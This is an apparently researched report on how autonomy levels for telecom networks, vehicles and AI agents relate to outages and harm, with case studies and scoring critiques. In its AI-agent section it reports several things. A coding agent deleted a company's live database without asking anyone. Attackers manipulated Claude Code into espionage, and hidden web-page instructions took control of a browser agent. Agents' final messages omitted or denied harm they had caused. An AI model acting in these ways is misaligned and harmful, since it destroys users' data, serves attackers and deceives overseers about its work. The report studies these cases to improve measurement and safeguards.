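Another of TM Forum's formulas values reductions in interruption time by multiplying the time saved per user by the number of users and the average revenue per user. For 10 million customers who pay $50 a month, avoiding a 12-hour outage would be worth about $8.3 million. This may be a sensible estimate of lost revenue, but the formula gives a failed call for an ambulance no more weight than any other failed call.

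### What regulators record

European regulators measure outages in lost user-hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the hours they lost service. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, compiled the national reports for the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). Authorities reported 188 significant incidents in 2024, up from 156 in 2023 and the most in any year since ENISA began counting in 2012. But lost service fell from 3,906 million user-hours in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024, or about four hours for every person in the EU.

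Some causes did far more damage per incident than others:

| Technical cause in 2024 | Incidents | User-hours lost | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable cuts | 41 | 331 million | 8 million |
| Faulty software changes or updates | 29 | 524 million | 18 million |
| Software bugs | 23 | 142 million | 6 million |
| Floods | 8 | 318 million | 40 million |

The rows overlap because one incident can have several causes, such as when a flood breaks a cable. Elsewhere in their report, Naydenov and colleagues give a slightly lower total for software changes, 515 million.

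These categories don't show how autonomous a network was. ENISA counts some faulty software changes as human errors and others as system failures. An outage could be counted as human error whether an engineer typed a bad command or wrote a bad rule that a program then applied, although the network in the second case is more automated.

ENISA's public database of outages includes the cause, the equipment involved, the number of users affected and the duration, but not the operator's name or autonomy level. TM Forum published its questionnaire scores under labels such as "Europe 4" instead of company names. An outsider therefore can't match a company's score with its outages, even if the company appears in both datasets.

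The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires wireless operators to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 people losing service for half an hour. But the FCC presumes these reports to be confidential, according to its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). Regulators know which operator had each outage, so they could compare outages with claimed autonomy levels if they also asked operators for their levels.

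Combining data from different countries requires care. Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, warns in *Incident Reporting* (2026) that a small country with low reporting thresholds could outweigh larger ones in ENISA's database, which now covers many industries besides telecom. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Naydenov and colleagues note that most countries have lowered their thresholds in recent years, which could explain some of the rise in incidents. The EU also replaced its reporting rules in October 2024, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

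Much of the lost service also has causes that an operator's autonomy level would barely affect. Natural events such as floods and storms accounted for 605 million user-hours, 35% of the total. Software can sometimes send traffic around a broken cable, but it can't repair a flooded building, and TM Forum's own design for Level 4 leaves physical repairs to people. Boasman-Patel and colleagues forecast in 2019 that operators would repair services within seconds at Level 4, but this could therefore come true only for faults that software can fix or avoid.

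In 2024, authorities attributed 65 of the 188 incidents to third-party failures. An operator's level may indicate little about third parties such as contractors or power companies. In Portugal, supplier failures, accidents and natural events together caused most of the incidents that operators reported to the regulator in 2025, according to Lisboeta's *Anacom says security incidents increased by 6% in 2025* (2026).

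### Rogers, July 2022

Official investigations of single outages give much more detail about what people and software did. On July 8, 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, home internet and business services across the whole country. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for nearly a day. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' report for Canada's telecom regulator, describes what happened:

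1. Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases and had rated the whole project as high risk.
2. After the first five phases went well, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth to "Low". Staff therefore didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from higher up.
3. At 4:43 a.m., staff who were tidying up the settings of some routers deleted a filter. It had limited how much routing information these routers sent to the core.
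4. The routers flooded the core with more information than it could process. Rogers had not set an overload limit on the core routers, and they began failing within two minutes.
5. Engineers working remotely couldn't reach the equipment to fix it, because the network they used for repairs ran through the same core. Many couldn't call each other either, because they had Rogers phones. The company sent out SIM cards from its competitors.
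6. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because it had made several changes that night and didn't know which one to reverse.

Many customers couldn't reach 911. Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another company's network.

People chose the change and made the mistake, which looks like work at a low level of autonomy on 3GPP's grid. But software had earlier removed the checks that might have caught the mistake. The algorithm rated the sixth phase low risk because the first five had succeeded, much as a person stops checking a machine that has worked well so far. Xona Partners found that the low rating went against industry norms, which call for close scrutiny of this kind of change.

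A higher autonomy level would not necessarily have prevented the Rogers outage. In TM Forum's design for Level 4 fault handling, people still review high-risk commands. If a Level 4 network had used Rogers' algorithm to decide which commands were high risk, nobody would have had to review the command that caused the outage.

The autonomy level also wouldn't have predicted how far the failure spread, which depended on the missing overload limit and on the single core that carried both mobile and home services. Xona Partners considered the shared core a common design choice that balances cost against performance, not a flaw. Rogers has since decided to build a separate core for its mobile network, which should keep a similar failure from taking down everything at once but wouldn't change the company's autonomy level. Some of its other improvements, such as better automatic reversal of failed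 changes, would increase automation and should also reduce risk.

### AT&T, February 2024

AT&T's nationwide outage began with a similar mistake, but automation had a larger part in what followed. The FCC gives these times, in US Central Time:

| Time on February 22, 2024 | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:42 a.m. | An employee set up a new piece of equipment incorrectly, and nobody did the required peer review | People |
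| 2:42 a.m. | Another employee added the equipment to the live network | People |
| 2:45 a.m. | Other equipment passed the error on, and the network entered "protect mode", disconnecting every device | Automation |
| By 5:00 a.m. | Engineers had removed the faulty equipment and restored the part of the network that serves emergency workers | People |
| Following hours | Phones all tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the registration system | Automation |
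| 12:30 p.m. | Registrations returned to normal after engineers rebooted systems and limited access to congested ones, but some calls still failed | People |

The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls. Over 25,000 calls to 911 failed. The loss was about 250 million device-hours if every device was offline for only the two hours or so that engineers needed to reverse the change, or 1.5 billion if every device was offline for 12 hours. The higher figure is close to the total that ENISA recorded for all 188 European incidents that year. The true figure is between the two, because most phones had reconnected by early morning.

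Protect mode resembles the safe stop that SAE requires of a Level 4 car, since the network detected a problem and shut down to prevent something worse. A stopped car usually inconveniences a few people, but this shutdown cut off everyone. Shutting down may still have been better than staying up, because AT&T designed protect mode to keep failures from spreading to other systems, and its 4G equipment kept broadcasting the government's emergency alerts throughout. To judge whether protect mode reduced harm overall, investigators would have to estimate what would have happened without it.

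The FCC concluded that a suitable control on the neighboring equipment would have prevented the outage. Rogers' core routers had lacked a similar safeguard.

Faster automatic repair would have had a limited effect, because reversing the change took close to two hours, while clearing the congestion and related problems took more than 10. Even if a Level 4 system had removed the faulty equipment within seconds, millions of phones would still have tried to reconnect at once. More registration capacity would have shortened the outage, and a gradual restart might have too. Rogers limited how quickly phones could reconnect when it restored its network.

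TM Forum doesn't list levels for Rogers or AT&T, so these cases can't show whether companies at higher levels have smaller outages. The size of the failures would have been easier to predict for someone who knew how many customers depended on one core, whether routers could reject a flood of bad information, and whether engineers had another way into the network.

### Many small faults or a few large ones

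One theory is that automation reduces the number of small faults but occasionally causes large ones. Software repairs minor problems before customers notice them, but it can also spread an error across the network within minutes. Both outages fit this theory. Deleting one filter at Rogers caused a nationwide outage, whereas a technician who miswires one mast cuts off only a neighborhood.

But these two outages attracted official investigations because they were so large, and they can't show how often automated networks fail. Supporters of automation can also point out that people made the first mistake in both cases and that software could have enforced the checks they skipped. AT&T has since introduced procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms that peer review has taken place. China Mobile goes further and aims for a "lights-out factory", in which software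 completes every step without human intervention, so there are fewer human errors. In Europe, human errors accounted for 402 million lost user-hours in 2024, or 23% of the total, so automation could prevent substantial losses if the software doesn't introduce errors of its own.

The European figures partly support the theory. Faulty software changes led to more than twice as many lost user-hours on average as cable cuts, as one would expect if software errors spread further than physical damage. But floods led to greater losses than either, so large outages don't require automation.

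The figures also vary too much from year to year to reveal a trend. Faulty software changes caused about 15% of incidents in both 2023 and 2024, but the service lost to them fell from 2,731 million user-hours to about 520 million. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that the overall fall in lost service may reflect better outage management and stronger infrastructure. The fall may also have occurred because 2023 had a few enormous failures and 2024 had none. Meanwhile, the number of incidents that authorities classed as having a very large impact rose from 77 to 92.

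The bigger difficulty is that operators report only significant incidents, so a fault that software fixes in 10 seconds never appears in the records. The data therefore include all of automation's largest failures but leave out most of the benefits that supposedly offset them.

A hypothetical example shows why an operator couldn't settle the matter from its own experience. The operator has 1,000 small faults a year, each of which would cause 1,000 user-hours of lost service. Automation fixes 990 of them before anyone loses service, preventing the loss of 990,000 user-hours. It also adds a 1% chance each year of an outage as large as Rogers', in which 12 million customers lose service for 24 hours, or 288 million user-hours. The expected extra loss is 2.88 million user-hours a year, nearly three times the loss prevented. The automation would avoid increasing the expected loss only if the added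 chance of such an outage were no more than about one in 290 a year.

The operator would probably never notice that it had made a bad trade. If the large outage has a 1% chance of happening each year, the operator has about a 60% chance of going 50 years without it. Until then, its managers would see only faster repairs and happier customers.

Regulators could learn sooner by combining many operators' records and by studying errors that safeguards stopped. They could learn some of the same things from a faulty change contained by an overload limit as from Rogers' outage, and no one would lose service. ENISA already has a category for near misses, but national authorities filed only one report under it in 2024.

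## AI agents: measured autonomy against estimated risk

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides the largest public dataset on AI agents. It includes autonomy ratings for nearly a million actions, but not whether any of them did harm. Telecom regulators, by contrast, record how much service each outage disrupts but rarely know how autonomous the network was.

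### How Anthropic scored the actions

Anthropic's customers build their own agents on Claude. The company can see each tool call along with the instructions and conversation around it, but it has no reliable way to link separate calls into one session. It therefore studied the calls one at a time:

1. It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls.
2. Claude gave each call a risk score from 1 to 10. A 1 means that nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm.
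3. Claude scored autonomy on the same scale. An agent that seems to be following explicit human instructions scores low, and one that operates independently scores high.
4. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the two scores for each cluster. It dropped clusters with too few calls or customers.

Anthropic did not define each score, so that Claude could consider factors nobody had anticipated. The scores are therefore better for comparing actions than for judging any single one, and an autonomy score of 8 does not correspond to a level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

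Some of the clusters that Anthropic listed differ sharply:

| What the agents were doing | Average autonomy | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking automatically that computer systems are working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
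| Moving sodium metal and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting disguised code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The health checks and the stolen keys have the same autonomy score but very different risk scores. The chemical handling has a higher risk score than the health checks even though people direct it much more closely. One would expect this if people consider the stakes when choosing how much freedom to give an agent.

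A correlation calculated from these clusters would be misleading, because Anthropic listed them for having a high average on one scale or the other. Suppose 10 out of 100 clusters have high risk, 10 have high autonomy, and the two are unrelated. One cluster would be high on both, nine on risk alone, nine on autonomy alone, and 81 on neither. A list of extreme cases would contain 19 clusters and omit the 81. On that list, only one of the 10 high-risk clusters would have high autonomy, compared with all nine of the others. Risk would seem to fall steeply as autonomy rose, purely because the list left out the clusters that were low on both.

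Anthropic also plotted all the clusters large enough to include, but its post does not report an overall correlation. Most clusters have low risk scores, while their autonomy scores vary widely, and only a few score high on both. Treating high autonomy as a warning of high risk would therefore have produced many false alarms.

### How closely people supervise

Claude also estimated that 73% of calls involved a person in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. By its estimates, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws.

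Anthropic suggests two reasons for the difference. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more independence. If agents also make more mistakes on complex tasks, people are less involved where errors are more likely.

All these figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, "no human involved" was nearly always correct, but "human involved" was sometimes wrong. This can happen, for example, when an agent is moderating a person's message, because the conversation contains that person's words.

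Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be true, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone has caught a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help.

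Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its autonomy therefore depends on the user and the task as well as the design, so one product can operate at several autonomy levels in a day.

### Estimated risk and observed harm

Anthropic's risk score is closer to what this report calls severity. It measures how bad the consequences could be if an action went wrong. It doesn't account for how often actions go wrong or how often people catch the errors, so the laboratory cluster could have a perfect safety record and still score 4.8.

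About 8,000 calls in the sample (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Whether an action can be undone may also depend on something outside the call, such as whether a deleted file has a backup.

Scoring calls in isolation also hides harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might read a password, connect to a server and delete a folder, and only the whole sequence would reveal that it was working on the wrong server. Sampling by call gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. A coding agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times as much as an agent that makes a single large payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

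Anthropic could not tell whether the actions had real effects. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it doesn't know whether anyone carried out the cryptocurrency trades. Removing the tests might considerably lower the number of risky, highly autonomous actions.

Anthropic also supplied both the data and the rater, Claude. Agents built on other companies' models may behave differently, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Claude scored both risk and autonomy. If it tends to rate actions as riskier when there is no sign of a supervisor, the two scores will rise together even if the actual danger is the same. Outside researchers could test for this by using one rater for risk and another for autonomy.

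Anthropic's study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found low average risk, but this may not last because agents are gaining more power to act. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites research from the UK AI Security Institute in which tools for taking action grew from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months.

### Reading autonomy from an agent's code

Another way to measure autonomy is to read the code that runs an agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. Reviewers don't have to run the agent, so the assessment is cheap and can't do any damage. They look for particular settings in the code and score five attributes:

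| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Sealed off, with limits on internet access, memory or computing power | Sealed off from the host computer | Open access to the host computer and the internet |
| Coordination of agents | Fixed in advance | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit |
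| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The first two attributes concern the impact an agent could have, which Feng and colleagues would call agency, and the other three concern oversight. Two of the applications show why it helps to keep these groups separate. GPT-Academic can run any code, with open access and no limit on exchanges, but it always consults its user. AutoTx scores in the middle on four attributes and never consults its user. If each attribute were worth one to three points, GPT-Academic would total 12 and AutoTx 11, although they differ on four of the five attributes.

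Three researchers scored the applications. Their overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed fairly well about human involvement (0.65) but poorly about what actions an agent could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools. The method is therefore least reliable for an agent's possible actions, which may matter most for harm.

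Reviewers also can't tell from code how people use an agent. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so a reviewer reading its settings might give it a low autonomy score, but many experienced users turn approval off. Reviewers can also misread some settings. An AutoGen agent set to consult its user at every step may continue without an answer if the developer has also given it an automatic reply.

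Still, default settings matter because many developers keep them. Cihon and colleagues found that most of the applications used AutoGen's defaults consistently, but Composio repeatedly overrode the default that confines code to a sealed environment. A regulator could search public code for changes like this before anyone reports an accident.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't read the code of most commercial agents and have to rely on what the developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected this information for 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. They rated each agent's autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale and checked eight kinds of safety information, such as test results and safeguards.

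| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy level | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | 60% |
| Business platforms | 13 | 1–2 while people design an agent, often 3–5 once it is running | 66% |

Developers therefore disclose the least about the types of agent with the highest autonomy levels. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, operates at Levels 4 to 5 and works on its own once a user gives it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no third-party testing.

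Developers may have safeguards they haven't documented publicly, and autonomy is only one possible reason for the gap. Large AI companies published the most about safety, and Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Business platform providers tend to treat safety as data security and leave many safeguards to their customers.

The index also lists known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. These are two of the five browser agents (40%) and six of the other 25 (24%). One fewer case among browser agents would lower their share to 20%, so the difference means little. Because browser agents read web pages that anyone can write, they are particularly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a page for the agent to follow. This danger comes from what the agent reads as well as from how little its user supervises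 it.

### Three incidents

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. A news report in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes how the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and, without asking anyone, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway.

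The volume held the company's live data. Its deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder, Jer Crane, blames the systems around the model more than the model itself. Railway let a single command erase a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume, and the agent's access token had broad permissions. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026) reports that the company eventually got its data back.

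The second case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. As Liu and colleagues summarize it, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 targets worldwide, and the agent carried out 80–90% of the attack by itself. In the third case, security researchers demonstrated in 2025 that hidden instructions on a web page could control Comet. They also showed that attackers could use specially written links to extract data from services connected to it, though the case involved no known theft.

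The three cases can be roughly coded as follows:

| | PocketOS | Espionage campaign | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | 4 or 5, since nobody approved the deletion | Probably 4, since people still did some of the work | 4–5 |
| Access | Live data and backups | Systems belonging to about 30 targets | Web pages and connected services |
| Reversibility | Poor, because the backups were on the same volume | None for copied information | None for leaked data |

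The autonomy level would have flagged all three cases, but also the agents that send meeting reminders. Access and reversibility distinguish the three cases from the reminder agents much better. A mistaken reminder can't be unsent, but it does little damage because the agent has no access to anything important.

An assessment of access might also have failed at PocketOS. TechYes reports that the company hadn't realized what the token allowed. Someone filling in a risk form would probably have described routine work on a test system with backups available, and rated both access and reversibility as safe. Only checking what the token could do and where the backups were would have revealed the danger.

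An approval step might have prevented the deletion, but a person who believed that the volume belonged to the test system could have approved it. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action still allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Interrupting the agent would have been even harder, because the deletion took nine seconds. A token limited to the test system would have blocked the deletion even if nobody was watching.

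The espionage case shows a different limit of the levels. They describe how much the user supervises the agent, but here the users were the attackers. If Claude Code had asked them to approve every step, the approvals would have slowed the attack but not protected the victims.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) supports the emphasis on access. Of 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 23 came from an agent acting on the wrong target and 21 from authority that nobody had checked. The paper recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, which limits the damage from such mistakes.

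### What incident databases lack

Three cases can't show whether harm is more common at higher levels. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) offers a larger sample, with records sorted into four autonomy groups. The first two rows below come from its 336 main records and the last from its full catalog:

| | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
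| Records in which harm occurred | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Share with harm after adjusting for how cases became public | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

Most of the apparent steep rise in harm with autonomy disappears after the adjustment, which estimates what each group would look like if all four had the same mix of sources. Researchers who responsibly reported a weakness supplied 57 of the 83 assistant records but only 20 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents. Harm had occurred in only one of those 57 assistant records.

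The adjusted figures are too uncertain to show that autonomy makes no difference. The approval group includes just one case from real use and one from the registry's "safety failure" category. In the two larger groups, harm was more common with fully autonomous agents than with semi-autonomous ones among cases from real use (17 of 17 versus 24 of 35), but less common among safety failures (13 of 16 versus 16 of 17).

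Even a perfect adjustment would give only the share of recorded cases that did harm. Calculating a rate of harm would also require knowing how much agents were used at each autonomy level. Larger collections, such as the AI Incident Database, have the same limit. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), that database held 1,480 alleged harms and near harms by May 2026, going back to 2003.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 incidents and finds that those involving high autonomy include harm to people who had never used the agent, actions that nobody could undo, and lapses in supervision while the system still seemed to be working. These incidents are good reason for concern, but they don't show how common such outcomes are.

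Public records also leave out much of what investigators need. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* could not reproduce 12 of the cases it tried, mostly because the reports omitted what had led the agent to the harmful step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep or share activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Public records can also contain errors. The news report on PocketOS in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, April 25, although that Friday was April 24. An AI system wrote the summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

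An agent's account of what happened is a poor substitute for logs. In the same replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. Some details of the PocketOS deletion come from the agent's own account, so they may be wrong.

Incident collections also depend on which companies are open about their failures. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models and three from OpenAI. A company that published nothing would add no such cases, so these counts don't show how often each company's agents misbehave. METR warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

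AI companies could fill the largest gap by counting confirmed incidents per million tool calls at each level of autonomy. Anthropic could start with Claude Code, where it can follow an entire session and see whether the user had turned approval off.

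## What a single number leaves out

Two systems at the same autonomy level can differ in where they operate, which tasks they run without people, and how much damage one error can do. Even if AI companies published incident rates for every level, a customer would still have to judge whether a particular agent was typical of its level. The same is true of vehicles and networks.

### The operating domain

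SAE International's examples of Level 4 include a vehicle that follows a set route around a university campus and a feature that drives on a motorway. Suppose the campus vehicle is a small shuttle and the motorway feature drives a loaded truck. J3016 gives no masses or speeds, so the ones below are assumptions. Brakes or a crash must absorb a vehicle's kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed.

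| | Campus shuttle | Motorway truck |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 4 | 4 |
| Mass | 3,600 kg | 36,000 kg |
| Speed | 5 m/s (11 mph) | 25 m/s (56 mph) |
| Kinetic energy | 45,000 joules | 11,250,000 joules |
| Braking distance, slowing by 5 m/s each second | 2.5 m | 62.5 m |

The truck has 10 times the mass and five times the speed, so it has 10 × 5², or 250, times the kinetic energy. That figure overstates the difference in danger to a pedestrian. Both vehicles are so much heavier than a person that the extra mass matters little, which leaves the factor of 25 from speed. The full 250 is more relevant if the truck hits a line of stationary cars.

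The truck's crashes would probably be worse than the shuttle's, but it might have fewer of them because it rarely meets pedestrians, while the shuttle passes students all day. Their shared autonomy level does not help predict either difference.

The domain also affects how safe the fallback is, because even a Level 4 vehicle can fall back by stopping in its current lane. A shuttle that stops there blocks a path for a few minutes, but a truck becomes a 36-ton obstacle in fast traffic.

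SAE addresses this by stating the level together with the ODD, a combination it calls a "usage specification". This distinguishes "Level 4, on motorways, at up to 56 mph" from "Level 4, on one campus route, at up to 11 mph". However, SAE's examples of ODD conditions include speed, road type, weather and roadside barriers, but not vehicle weight. A 1,800 kg car could have the same usage specification as the truck but a twentieth of its kinetic energy at the same speed.

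SAE notes that a manufacturer may also limit an ODD for business reasons, such as how much revenue a route would bring in. A narrow ODD is therefore not always a sign of caution or weak technology.

### Adding up task scores

SAE forbids fractional levels, but telecom operators use them routinely. In November 2025, for example, the Thai operator AIS had a validated score of 3.8 for handling faults in its radio network, according to Bain & Company. Assessors arrive at fractions because they score many small tasks and combine the results.

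ETSI's *Fixed Network Autonomous Network level definition and evaluation* (2025) describes one way to do this for fiber networks:

1. The operator chooses a type of network and a kind of work, such as setting up new broadband connections.
2. It selects a few typical scenarios and divides each into sub-tasks.
3. Assessors give every sub-task a whole-number score from 0 to 5.
4. They multiply each score by a weight and add up the results to get a score for the scenario. The weights in a scenario sum to 1.
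5. They combine the scenario scores in the same way.

The operator sets the weights, which may reflect how important or difficult each task is. ETSI offers the weighted average as an example and allows other methods.

Suppose a network has six equally weighted tasks. Five are at Level 2. The sixth, changing the routing in the core of the network, is at Level 5, so software does it without any human involvement. An error there could cut off every customer. The average level is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 5) ÷ 6, or 2.5. Someone who saw only that average would reasonably assume that people still make most of the decisions. They do in the five Level 2 tasks, but they make none in the routing task, which is the most dangerous.

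An obvious alternative is to report the highest score instead of the average. Two more invented networks show how the rules compare:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core routing | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Reports on energy use | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Each of four other tasks | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Network C has the highest average autonomy level, and A and B have the same average. Ranking the networks by their highest score instead singles out A, but also B, where the unsupervised software can do nothing worse than produce a wrong report. The ARC scoring method for AI agents, which put a temperature converter in its top risk tier, has the same weakness as using the highest score.

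Under a third rule, in 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, a workflow reaches Level 3 only if the system does all of the execution and awareness tasks by itself. Network A's less automated tasks would probably keep it at Level 2. The same network could be at Level 2, 2.5 or 5, depending on the rule.

An assessor can tell A from B only by identifying the task that could cut off every customer and reporting its level, which is 5 in A and 2 in B. The higher level does not prove that A is riskier. Staff caused the Rogers outage by deleting a filter, and good routing software might make fewer such mistakes.

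Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If the operator of network A gave core routing half the total weight because it is important, the rating would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. Operators advertise high ratings as progress, so the network would look better because its most dangerous task runs unsupervised.

A published example gives such tasks very little weight. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has its own scoring method, M.3385, whose Japanese edition is the Telecommunication Technology Committee's *Intelligence levels evaluation framework of artificial intelligence enhanced telecom operation and management* (2026). It rates "intelligence" from 1 to 5, and a task scores 2 if the system follows fixed rules and 5 if it follows policies that an AI creates and revises by itself.

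An appendix applies the method to troubleshooting on a 5G network. Assessors set the weights by comparing items in pairs and judging how much more important one is than the other. They then score 15 tasks in five stages:

| Stage | Average score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | 2.49 | 0.10 | 0.249 |
| Collecting data | 4.00 | 0.26 | 1.040 |
| Analysis | 3.60 | 0.48 | 1.728 |
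| Decision | 2.59 | 0.11 | 0.285 |
| Carrying out the action | 3.40 | 0.05 | 0.170 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 3.472 |

Three of the 15 tasks come closest to causing an outage: testing a proposed fix in a simulation, deciding whether to use it, and applying it to network equipment. Together they make up only 8% of the rating, and they currently score 2, 2 and 4. If an AI that wrote its own policies took over all three, each would score 5, but the network's rating would rise only from 3.47 to 3.64. Improving data collection from 4 to 5 would raise the rating more, to 3.73, with much less danger to customers.

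These weights are reasonable for measuring how intelligent the whole operation is, since analysis is most of the intellectual work, but they are unsuitable for estimating risk. Both ETSI and the ITU suggest weighting tasks by importance and difficulty. An assessor could count potential harm as part of importance, but neither method requires it.

Real scores vary a good deal between tasks. In the self-assessments that Bain & Company analyzed, operators averaged 3.9 for saving energy but only 1.9 for managing changes to the network. An operator with those two scores would average 2.9. The Rogers and AT&T outages both began with a change to the network, so someone worried about outages would want to see the score for managing changes on its own.

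### Reach

Reach here means how much a system can affect when it makes an error, including accounts, equipment, data and people. Reach can vary greatly while the autonomy level stays the same.

Consider an invented agent that processes 10,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $2,000 each. It works unattended, which puts it at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and can email suppliers with questions. It makes an error on one invoice in 1,000, or 10 a month. The company could set it up in four ways:

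| What the agent may do | Data it can open | Can the company undo an error? | Harm from 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record invoices in the accounts | Invoices | Yes, for about $5 of staff time | $50 |
| Record and pay invoices | Invoices | The bank recovers 90% of wrong payments | $2,000 |
| Record and pay invoices | Invoices | No, payments are final | $20,000 |
| Record invoices in the accounts | Invoices and payroll | Not if it emails a payroll file to a supplier | $50, or the bank details of 500 employees |

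The agent uses the same model, makes the same number of errors and has the same autonomy level in every row. Permission to pay raises the expected loss from $50 to $2,000, and making those payments final raises it to $20,000, or 400 times the original. Access to payroll files adds a kind of harm that is hard to express in dollars. In Anthropic's clusters of tool calls, risk varied similarly among highly autonomous actions.

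A system can have wide reach even at a low autonomy level. According to 3GPP's *Generic autonomy capability description for management system*, a network at Level 1 for fault management can restart equipment, switch to backup hardware and return to an earlier version of its software. People specify the rules for these actions, but a badly written rule could still make the network restart the wrong equipment.

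An agent's reach can also change suddenly. A manufacturer decides where a driving feature will work before selling it, but an employee can give an agent a new password in a few seconds. The agent's autonomy level stays the same, and the company may not realize what the password allows, as happened with the access token at PocketOS.

### How much detail to add

Defenders of the levels can reply that these examples misuse them, since nobody has to give a whole network or company one number. SAE rates one driving feature at a time. TM Forum's *New AN Level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4* (2025) lists seven scenarios that operators can assess separately, including radio faults, change management and energy efficiency. 3GPP also starts by assessing single scenarios. ETSI's *Study on evaluation of autonomous network levels* (2025), which reproduces a 3GPP report, leaves any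 numerical score to the evaluator and recommends against standardizing such scores.

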